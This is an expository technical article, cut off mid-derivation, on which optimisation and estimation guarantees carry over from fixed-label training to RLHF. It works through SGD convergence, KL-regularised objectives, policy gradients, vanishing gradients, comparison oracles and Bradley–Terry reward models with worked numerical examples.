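# Training on human judgement instead of fixed labels: which learning guarantees hold

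## What does gradient training guarantee when the labels are fixed?

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the correct output, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or a house labelled with its sale price. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the model until its outputs come close to these labels. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, the error falls, training converges, and a model that does well on a large enough sample also does well on new examples of the same kind.

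Many current systems, especially chatbots, go through a further round of training for which nobody has written down the correct outputs. People score the model's answers or pick the better of two, and training moves the model towards what they approve of. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The older theorems about fixed labels do not automatically apply to this kind of training. It raises three separate questions: whether training converges, whether it recovers what the judge wants, and whether what the judge wants is good work. All three are easier to understand by comparison with the fixed-label case.

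### One step of gradient descent

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function gives each output a penalty based on how far it is from the label. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training sample, from the expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution the examples come from. Practitioners don't know that distribution, so they lower the empirical risk and need a separate argument about the expected risk.

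The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it:

new θ = θ − γ∇f(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, f for the loss as a function of θ, and γ for the step size, or learning rate.

The smallest model has a single parameter, which is also its output. If the output is 0.4 and the label is 1, the squared loss, with the customary factor of ½, is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18. The slope is the output minus the label, −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the new output is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The error falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the loss from 0.18 to 0.045. Another step halves the error again. A step size of 2.5 would instead move the output to 1.9, where the error is 0.9, and the next step would increase the error to 1.35.

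What separates the good step size from the bad one is the curvature of the loss. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. For any such loss, as Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove, one step obeys the descent inequality:

f(θ − γ∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − γ(1 − γL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖²

If γ is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero, the subtracted term is positive and the loss must fall. In the example, L is 1. By the inequality, the loss must drop by at least 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.135, which is exactly how much it dropped. The step size of 2.5 exceeds the limit of 2.

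Gradient descent can lower the loss without reaching the lowest possible value. It stops moving at any stationary point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. That may be the best setting, a local minimum with a higher loss, or a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some directions. Weissmann notes that, under suitable regularity conditions, gradient descent from a random start with small enough constant steps avoids strict saddles (those with negative curvature in at least one direction) with probability one. This result holds in the limit and does not bound how long the escape takes.

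### What stochastic gradient descent guarantees

Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only the gradient of the loss on one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. That gradient is unbiased, meaning its average over the random choice equals the gradient over the whole sample. A single step can still increase the total loss, so the guarantees concern expected values. Their strength depends on the shape of the loss, and Garrigos and Gower give a theorem for each case that matters here.

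If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), SGD gets close to the lowest possible loss. When the step size is proportional to 1/√T, the average of the parameters over T steps has an expected loss at most a constant divided by √T above the minimum. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. If the step size stays the same however long the run is, the bound stops improving at a level set by the step size and by how much the gradients of single examples still differ at the optimum.

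If we assume only that the loss is smooth, the result is much weaker. It bounds the smallest expected squared gradient over the first T steps, again by a constant over √T, so at some step the run came near a stationary point. The theorem does not bound how far the loss is from its lowest value, and it does not guarantee that the last setting, which most people would keep, is near a stationary point.

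Between these two cases lies a condition that Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published in 1963. It requires that for some positive number μ, everywhere,

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f⋆)

where f⋆ is the lowest loss. Wherever the loss is above its minimum, the ground must slope, and the higher the loss the steeper the slope. So every stationary point is a global optimum, even though the loss need not be convex. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition and with a small enough constant step size, the expected gap is at most a shrinking term plus a fixed floor. The shrinking term loses the fraction γμ of its size at every step. If γμ is 0.1, it falls tenfold about every 22 steps. The floor is proportional to the step size, and it disappears when one setting of the parameters fits every example perfectly.

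In their retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) describe the limits of the condition they named. The constant μ can be arbitrarily small, and Francis Bach pointed out to them in 2015 that the "fast" rate may then be slower, over any reasonable number of steps, than the ordinary rate for convex losses. (If γμ is one in a million, a tenfold improvement takes about 2.3 million steps.) More seriously, the condition cannot hold everywhere for the usual training losses of neural networks, because these have stationary points that are not global optima. Local versions may hold in the region where training takes place. Early proofs of this required very wide networks, squared error and the ability to fit the data exactly, but later work has relaxed all three requirements.

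Even with perfect fixed labels, the only general guarantee for a large neural network is that training approaches a stationary point. Any stronger guarantee depends on local conditions that are hard to check. Training on human judgement should therefore be compared with these limited guarantees rather than with an ideal.

### Optimisation, estimation and validity

Everything so far concerns optimisation, meaning that the loss on the given objective falls. Weissmann distinguishes this from approximation (whether the chosen class of models contains anything close to the truth) and generalisation (whether a fit to the sample holds on unseen data). For a comparison with human judgement, it is useful to distinguish three guarantees: optimisation, estimation and validity.

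Estimation means that low error on the sample implies low error on new examples from the same source. In the simplest case, the model is chosen before looking at the data and then tested on m independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). About 6,600 examples are therefore enough to estimate the true rate to within two percentage points with 99% confidence.

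Training breaks one condition of this calculation because it selects a model for how well it fits the sample. To correct for this, we can require the bound to hold for all candidate models at once. With a million candidates, the number of examples needed rises to about 24,000. The increase is modest because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For large neural networks, counting candidates is usually too crude to be useful, and explaining why they generalise requires more refined methods.

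Garrigos and Gower note that their SGD results for convex and PL losses also hold when the objective is a true expectation. If every step uses a fresh example from the source, the optimisation theorem therefore applies directly to the expected risk.

Validity means that the loss measures what somebody wants. No theorem of optimisation or statistics guarantees this. A model that predicts sale prices with little error may be a poor guide to which houses are pleasant to live in. With fixed labels, validity rarely comes up in the mathematics, which takes the label as the thing to predict. The argument for validity depends on how people obtained the labels.

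These guarantees rest on four premises:

- **The loss has a usable derivative.** The descent inequality needs a smooth loss. Simply counting mistakes already fails this test: a tiny change in the parameters usually alters no answer at all, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Practitioners train on a smooth substitute instead.
- **The label does not depend on the learner.** The inequality compares two values of one and the same function f. If moving the parameters also moved the labels, the loss after the step would be a different function, and its value could be higher.
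- **Training and use draw on the same distribution.** The estimation bound concerns new examples from the source of the sample. For examples from elsewhere it is silent.
- **Errors in the labels average out.** Weissmann models a label as the true value plus random noise. If half the thermometers in a data set read 0.1 degrees high and half read 0.1 degrees low, with no pattern to which is which, squared loss leads to the right temperature. If all of them read 0.1 degrees high, the model learns to be 0.1 degrees wrong, and more data only makes it more certain of the wrong value.

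The first two premises mainly support optimisation, the third supports estimation, and the last is part of the case for validity. One of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model trained on readings from biased thermometers still converges and predicts what those thermometers will show tomorrow.

### From labels to judgements

A judgement, meaning a person's verdict on something the model has produced, can take the place of a fixed label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists many forms of judgement, including numerical scores, binary approval, comparisons, rankings, corrections and comments in ordinary language. In all of them, according to the survey, the human defines and refines the objective during training, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer specifies the reward beforehand.

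When a reader gives an answer 7 out of 10, the score measures the answer's quality but does not include the answer that would have earned a 10, although a score seems to be the kind of judgement closest to a label. The score also comes without a formula that could be differentiated to find which change of wording would have raised it to 8, so the premise of a usable derivative is in doubt. The premise of an independent label fails too, because the scores depend on the model being trained. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as sampling outputs from the model and then applying a feedback function to them, so changing the model changes both the outputs and their scores.

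Comparisons share these difficulties and give less information each. A judgement that the first answer is better doesn't show how much better it is, or whether either answer is any good. Turning comparisons into numbers requires assuming some link between quality and choice. The most common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between two hidden scores. Training on comparisons, like training on scores, also undermines the premise of a common distribution. The pairs that people compare come from the model as it was when the pairs were collected, but training then changes the model and therefore the answels to which the learned judgements must apply. Even the prompts may not match later use, since Casper and colleagues observe that the conversations in feedback data are not guaranteed to match any particular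 distribution well.

When the aim is open-ended, such as "a helpful answer", averaging many judgements may not cancel their errors. A thousand different replies to one question may all be acceptable, and the judge has no key to check them against, so different judges can err in the same direction. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who, when asked to select text that meets certain constraints, come to prefer evasive or unsubstantial answers. Hiring more annotators with the same leaning would not correct this. The judgements also record approval, which can differ from quality. With fixed labels, validity (that the labels measure what they are meant to measure) was a background assumption, but here much depends on whether it holds.

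### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF is the standard way of turning such judgements into something that gradient methods can use. Casper and colleagues describe three steps.

1. *Collect feedback.* The current model produces outputs, for a chatbot typically pairs of conversations, and people state which of each pair they prefer.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A second network learns to give each output a score, so that its scores agree as closely as possible with the recorded verdicts.
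3. *Optimise the policy.* The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts it so that its outputs score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

In practice, developers often repeat the cycle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, count the stages slightly differently, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers people have written.

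According to Kaufmann et al., Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano et al. made the present method popular in 2017, but still used the older term. The name RLHF came into use some years later, as researchers began using the method for language models.

In the second step the labels are fixed again, because the recorded verdicts no longer change. The reward model is also an ordinary network with a differentiable loss, so fitting it to those verdicts is ordinary supervised learning. The guarantees for optimisation and estimation therefore apply, with all the reservations above, but only to predicting people's verdicts on outputs like those they judged. The third step uses the reward model outside that task, because the step's objective is an average over outputs from the new policy, which changes during training.

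### KL divergence and the regularised objective

This is one reason for the penalty in the third step. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the probability under the reference model, the model as it stood before training on judgements. Then

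KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

with the sum running over all answers y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Answers that the policy gives often and the reference model almost never gave make it large. If the policy gives an answer that was impossible under the reference model, it is infinite.

The KL-regularised objective, in the form that Raheja and Pochhi state, is to choose the policy that maximises

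average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Reinforcement learning can apply the penalty answer by answer, by subtracting β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) from the reward of each answer it samples.

Unusually for a training objective, this one has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the proof, we write the objective in terms of π⋆ as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π⋆.

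The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales them to sum to one. Suppose there are two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each with probability one half. With β = 1, the factors are e ≈ 2.72 and 1, so the optimal policy gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. Its objective value is 0.73 in reward minus 0.11 in penalty, or 0.62. Staying at the reference model would score 0.50, and always answering A would score only 0.31, because its penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.1, the factor for A becomes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the optimal policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

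The optimum also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives A only 1% of the time, the optimum with β = 1 raises this to less than 3%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. A light penalty can therefore make a rare answer the usual one because of a single point of reward, which is itself the reward model's estimate. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

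The formula gives the best possible distribution, but nobody computes it directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. Developers instead approach it by adjusting the network's parameters with gradient steps. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so it has a single peak, but it is generally not concave in the parameters of a neural network, where the general theory again guarantees only a stationary point. The formula is also exact only relative to r. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer by one point, the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor of 22,000 as if the point were deserved.

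## Can gradient training follow a judgement that has no formula?

Gradient training can follow a person's judgement, which has no derivative, by differentiating the model's probabilities instead. Training raises the model's expected score, which is the average of the judge's scores weighted by the probability of each answer. The model computes these probabilities with a differentiable formula, and changing its parameters changes them without changing the score the judge would give any particular answer.

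### The policy-gradient identity

For a single prompt, write r(y) for the judge's average approval of answer y, and π(y) for the probability that the policy gives it. The expected approval is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

and only π depends on θ. The gradient is therefore Σ r(y)∇π(y), a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. By the chain rule, however, ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y)∇ log π(y):

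∇J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

This is the policy-gradient identity. The gradient of expected approval equals the expectation of approval times the gradient of the log-probability.

Developers can estimate such an expectation by sampling. The model gives an answer, the judge scores it, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability as it would if that answer were a label. The score times this gradient averages to ∇J, so the estimate is unbiased. It stays unbiased even if the judge gives the same answer different scores, as long as the scores for each answer y average to r(y). Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

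The identity restores two premises of fixed-label training. J has a usable derivative even though r has none, and J remains the same function throughout training. This holds only if approval of any given answer stays fixed. If readers tire of a phrase because the model overuses it, r changes with θ and the identity leaves out a term. The KL penalty also depends on θ, but when β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is subtracted from the reward, the omitted term is −β E[∇ log π(y)], which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

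Training on approval therefore has the same guarantee as SGD on any smooth non-convex loss. If J is smooth and the gradient estimates have bounded variance, the run comes near a stationary point of expected approval at some step. Training on approval takes much more work, though, because the gradient estimates are very noisy and each step needs verdicts on fresh answers. The answers must be fresh because the expectation is over the current policy, which the previous step changed.

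### One step towards approval, one step towards a label

Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, which a reader approves of with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The model currently gives A 1% of the time, B 49% and C 50%, so its expected approval is 0.304.

Language models set their probabilities with the softmax function. Each option has an adjustable score, called a logit, and its probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If each answer has its own logit, the identity reduces to

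slope of J in the logit of y = π(y)(r(y) − J)

For A this is 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.304), or about 0.006. For B it is 0.096 and for C −0.102. If A were a fixed label, training would instead raise log π(A), whose slope in A's logit is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, about 166 times as large as the 0.006 above.

A step of size 1 along the approval gradient raises expected approval from 0.304 to 0.324, nearly all of it by making B more likely and C less likely. The probability of A stays at about 1%, whereas a step of the same size towards the label raises it to 4.3%. The label helps more because it identifies A as the right answer however rarely the model produces it, while a judge can approve of A only after the model has produced it, which happens about once in a hundred tries.

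These slopes are exact averages, which a developer has to estimate from verdicts. An estimate of A's slope from one answer and one thumbs-up or thumbs-down has a standard deviation of 0.094, about 16 times the slope. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the slope takes about 25,000 verdicts. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the current value of J, from every verdict. This leaves the average unchanged, because E[∇ log π(y)] is zero, and here it halves the number of verdicts needed to about 12,000. The label gives its slope without noise from one example. Few developers could pay people for this many verdicts, which is a strong reason to fit a reward model to a limited number of them and use it to score the remaining answers.

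### Do softmax policies reach the best answer?

A stationary point of J may not be the best policy. J is not concave even in the example, where the policy is tabular, meaning that every answer has its own logit. But Agarwal et al. proved that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the global optimum if the gradients are exact and the starting conditions give every situation some weight. Mei et al. then proved that the shortfall after T steps is at most a constant divided by T.

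For a single prompt, the main step of the argument takes one line. The best answer has some approval r⋆ and some probability π⋆, and the gradient's entry for its logit is π⋆(r⋆ − J). The whole gradient is at least as long as any one entry, so

‖∇J‖ ≥ π⋆(r⋆ − J)

The gradient is nonzero as long as the policy falls short of the best answer. The bound resembles the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition but is weaker near the optimum, where the gradient shrinks in proportion to the shortfall rather than to its square root. This is why the shortfall decreases like 1/T rather than by a constant fraction per step. The constant in the bound also depends on π⋆, which may be very small.

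An extreme case shows how long this can take. Suppose readers always approve of one answer and never of any other. In the limit of small steps, the probability of the good answer, π⋆, grows at a rate of at most 2π⋆². If the answer is 20 words long and the model gives each word a probability of one half, π⋆ starts at about one in a million. Reaching a probability of one half then takes a training time of at least half a million, where a step of size 1 counts as one unit. Each extra word doubles this time.

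Li et al. proved a more general result of this kind for tasks with many successive decisions. They constructed problems with only three possible actions in which softmax policy gradient, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting point, needs time at least exponential in the number of steps ahead that matter. Their construction does not carry over directly to the usual form of RLHF, which treats a whole answer as a single action. Still, it shows that global convergence does not by itself imply practical speed.

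### When all the likely answers score alike

Subtracting the baseline J turns the gradient into the average of (r(y) − J)∇ log π(y). If nearly every answer the model is likely to give scores about J, nearly every term in this average is close to zero, whether J is high or low. This includes the case where a good answer exists but the model rarely gives it.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a bound for any network that chooses its tokens (pieces of words) with a softmax. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a single prompt,

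‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 · L · G · σ^(2/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers, L is the length of an answer in tokens, and G is the largest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters. If σ shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100.

In the example, suppose training has raised B to 98% and left A and C at 1% each. Expected approval is 0.5, well below A's 0.9. The slopes are now 0.004 for A, 0 for B and −0.004 for C, so training has almost stopped. If A were a fixed label, its slope would still be 0.99.

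Razin and colleagues show that the problem also affects PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The Adam optimiser does not solve it, because Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient for a prompt need not vanish unless its loss is already near the minimum.

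GRUE is a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In tests with the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base, three of the datasets had a considerable number of prompts with almost no spread in reward, although the average reward was poor. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts. It also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on the datasets that had more of them. Higher learning rates, a temperature setting that spreads out the model's choices, and a bonus for varied answers did not adequately solve the problem.

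A short round of supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on labelled answers to 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on answers to all the prompts. Training on a few fixed labels can thus make the model's answers differ enough in quality for judgements to guide further training.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

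Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the size of the gradient depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived how this affects training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

They first proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores to the power −1/3. The scores are for the starting policy's answers, and their variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound on the time rises tenfold. Their proof shows that when the variance is low, the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are both small. The proof needs both because a gradient that starts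 small could still grow quickly if the higher derivatives were large.

For tabular policies with exact gradients, a perfectly accurate reward model can provably take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a chosen amount. From the same starting policy, a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can achieve the same increase in time proportional to 1/π(y). Here y is an answer with a high enough true reward that this model also scores far above the rest, and π(y) is the starting policy's probability of giving that answer.

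For example, suppose an accurate reward model scores the three answers at 0.9 for A, 0.101 for B and 0.100 for C. The order is right, but B and C, which make up 99% of the model's answers, are almost tied, so one step of size 1 raises readers' true approval by only about 0.0001. An inaccurate reward model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.1, which puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order. But because it separates B clearly from C, the same step raises true approval by 0.043, over 300 times as much. The inaccurate model is faster only temporarily. If training continues long enough, it leads to B and approval stops at 0.5, while the accurate model leads to A and an approval of 0.9.

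To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A high-quality reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human readers and defined the true reward. They trained five ordinary reward models on different mixes of answer pairs, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping the scores in the same order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they ran RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as each answer's baseline.

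The compressed model ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.111. The five ordinary models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The true reward rose much more slowly under the compressed model than under less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one of the ordinary models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Over longer runs, progress with the ordinary models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell.

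After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

Further experiments used public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward varied from one policy to another. This follows from the theory, because the variance in reward depends on which answers a policy tends to give. A single accuracy score therefore cannot show whether a reward model will train a particular policy quickly.

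### A judge who compares two settings

So far the judge has scored answers, and training has used the known formula for the model's probabilities. Sometimes an engineer has less to work with, such as two settings of a search engine, or two versions of a chatbot, and a person who can only say which one works better. Optimisation theorists call such a judge a comparison oracle.

Let f(θ) be an unobserved loss, where lower is better, and let d be the number of parameters. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) analyses the following form of the two-point comparison estimator.

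1. Draw a random direction u, a vector of length 1.
2. Form a second setting, θ + hu, at a small distance h from the current one.
3. Ask the judge which setting is better, for instance by comparing their responses to a randomly chosen prompt. Record C = 1 if the judge prefers θ, and C = −1 if the judge prefers θ + hu.
4. Compute (d/2h) · C · u.
5. Repeat with other random directions, take the average, and subtract a multiple of it from θ.

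To see why this works, suppose the judge is more reliable when the difference in loss is larger, as in the Bradley–Terry model. For a small difference, the probability of preferring θ is about one half plus c times the difference, where c measures how sensitive the judge is. The difference is about h times the slope of f in the direction u, so the average of C is about 2ch times this slope. Multiplying by (d/2h)u and averaging over all directions gives c∇f(θ), so the estimator points, on average, in the direction of the true gradient, even though nobody has measured the loss.

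The one-parameter model from the fixed-label case had an output of 0.4, a label of 1 and a slope of −0.6. Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge compares this output with one h = 0.1 away. The judge prefers 0.5 to 0.4 with probability 51.4%, and 0.3 to 0.4 with probability 48.4%. The slope estimates average −0.15, as expected for this judge's c of ¼. But each estimate is either +5 or −5, so bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the average takes about 110,000 comparisons, whereas the slope can be computed directly from the label.

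A larger h reduces this noise, because the variance is at most d²/(4h²) per comparison. But it also increases the bias, because the judge compares settings too far apart to show the slope at θ accurately. The best h depends on how smooth f is.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023) use a similar method for convex losses in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences*. In each round, the judge compares two points on opposite sides of the current setting, and the algorithm moves a fixed amount towards the better side. The algorithm also stores the best setting so far, and the judge makes one more comparison to decide whether the new setting should replace it.

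Asking about m pairs at once divides the number of rounds by m, for m up to d, but leaves the total number of comparisons about the same. Asking the judge to pick the best of m settings divides the number of rounds only by log m. Proofs for both cases show that no method can make better use of a larger m.

The main analysis assumes that the judge always answers correctly. If the judge instead errs with a fixed probability below one half, repeating each question and taking the majority verdict restores the guarantee, but the number of repetitions can be large. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 230 repetitions are enough to bring the error below 1% when the judge is right 60% of the time, and about 23,000 when the judge is right 51% of the time.

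Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, also require correct answers and convex preferences, but they measure success by the distance from the best points to the set of points that the judge finds exactly as good as the current one, and they bound this distance.

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the non-convex results matter more here. In these results, Chen and colleagues aim for a point where the length of c∇f is at most ε. At such a point, no small move of length h produces a setting that the judge prefers with probability much above ½ + εh, so the judge's answers alone define this goal.

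| Problem | Judge's answers | Goal | Comparisons, up to constants and logarithms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, convex | Correct, or wrong with a fixed probability below ½ | Loss within ε of the minimum | d/ε | Saha and colleagues |
| Smooth, strongly convex | As above | Loss within ε of the minimum | d log(1/ε) | Saha and colleagues |
| Convex preferences | Correct | Set of equally good points within distance ε of the best points | d/ε² | Scheinberg and Xiong |
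| Smooth, non-convex | More reliable for larger differences | c∇f no longer than ε | d²/ε⁶ | Chen and colleagues |
| As above, with smoothly changing curvature | More reliable for larger differences | c∇f no longer than ε | d²/ε⁵ | Chen and colleagues |

The rates are not directly comparable because ε measures different things in different rows. Strong convexity, in the second row, means the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

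The dependence on dimension is severe in the non-convex rows, since d² is 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters. A better algorithm would not help much. Chen and colleagues prove that any method using only this kind of comparison needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons to estimate c∇f at a single point to within ε, or d²/ε³ when the curvature changes smoothly, and their estimator matches both rates. The policy-gradient method avoids this search through parameter space because backpropagation computes how every parameter affects the probability of an answer, so the judge only has to supply the score.

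Noise from the prompts can leave a further error. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johanssson, 2025) studies a non-convex problem in which random conditions affect the two settings separately, as when a judge sees them on different prompts. Its theorem states that the gradient's average length falls like 1/√T to a floor set by the noise. But the last inequality in the proof contains another constant term, proportional to the distance h between the two settings. Because the theorem assumes a fixed h, some error remains even without noise. A smaller h would reduce this term but magnify the effect of the noise.

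### When errors carry information

For a single fixed loss, on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons by a judge who never errs are enough to find the direction of the gradient. But when the loss is an average over prompts, Chen and colleagues show that even unlimited error-free comparisons may not reveal whether to increase or decrease a parameter.

Their counterexample needs only one parameter and two equally common prompts. In one world, raising the parameter by one unit adds 3 to the loss on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second, so the average loss rises by 1. In another world, the same change adds 1 on the first prompt and subtracts 3 on the second, so the average loss falls by 1. In both worlds, a perfect judge says the change is bad for the first prompt and good for the second, so counting these verdicts cannot show which effect is larger.

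A judge who makes more mistakes on close calls does make it possible to tell the two worlds apart. Such a judge is more consistent about the first prompt than the second in the first world, and the reverse in the other. The frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is in each comparison, which a ranking alone does not. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern. If the judge makes mistakes at a constant rate, their frequency doesn't provide this information.

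### ComPO

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies comparison methods to language models with billions of parameters. To avoid the dependence on d, it assumes that the gradient is sparse, meaning roughly that only s of the d parameters matter much at any point, with s far smaller than d. The number of comparisons needed to come near a stationary point of a smooth non-convex loss is then proportional to s/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

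In this method a program, not a person, compares the two settings, using stored pairs of answers that people or other judges have already ranked. The program counts a new setting as better if that setting makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

The convergence theorem assumes that a single smooth loss agrees with this rule in every case, which is a hard condition to satisfy. Suppose setting P gives the preferred and the rejected answer probabilities of 0.20 and 0.20, setting Q gives them 0.30 and 0.30, and setting R gives them 0.25 and 0.10. Neither P nor Q beats the other under the rule, so they must have equal loss. The same is true of Q and R, so P and R must also have equal loss. But R beats P, because it gives the preferred answer a higher probability and the rejected answer a lower one. No such loss exists if the model can reach all three settings.

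The version Chen and colleagues tested also differs from the one in the theorem. It changes only the output layer, discards small entries of the estimated gradient, and skips a step when too few random changes bring an improvement. They applied it after DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on ranked pairs without a separate reward model), using 100 pairs whose two answers the model found almost equally likely. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 32.6% with DPO alone to 35.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena-Hard favours longer answers, and the model gave shorter ones after ComPO. The ComPO figures are the best of five runs, so they probably overstate the typical gain.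 They are evidence that the heuristic can help, but they do not test the theorem.

### One function behind the answers

Both routes to a gradient assume that a fixed function underlies the judgements. In the policy-gradient identity, a fixed function r gives the average approval of each answer. In most of the work on comparisons, a fixed loss f determines which setting the judge prefers, or at least how likely the judge is to prefer it. Scheinberg and Xiong point out that earlier methods treat comparisons as limited information about such a function, and that the guarantees for those methods are stated in terms of the function's values or gradients.

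Even when a function of this kind exists, comparisons do not fully determine it. Doubling f and halving the judge's sensitivity c leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The ambiguity is greater if the judge makes no errors, because any two functions that rank all points in the same order then produce the same answers. One may be smooth and convex and the other discontinuous. A guarantee that the loss is within ε of its minimum therefore depends partly on which function the analyst has chosen.

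These theorems do not apply if no single function fits people's choices, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scheinberg and Xiong work directly with the preference relation instead of a function, but they have to assume error-free answers. The usual model of a fallible judge assumes more mistakes on close calls, so it already needs a function to measure how close a call is.

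## When do comparisons determine a reward model, and how many are needed?

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the two answers' hidden scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

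Fitting a reward model means estimating these scores by supervised learning, where the input is a pair of answers and the fixed label is the recorded choice.

The logistic curve is an assumption about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that every answer has one true score, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's score, and that the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. A Gaussian distribution gives the Thurstone model, whose curve is slightly different.

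### The loss and its gradient

Write w for the answer the person preferred and l for the one they rejected. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

Its gradient is

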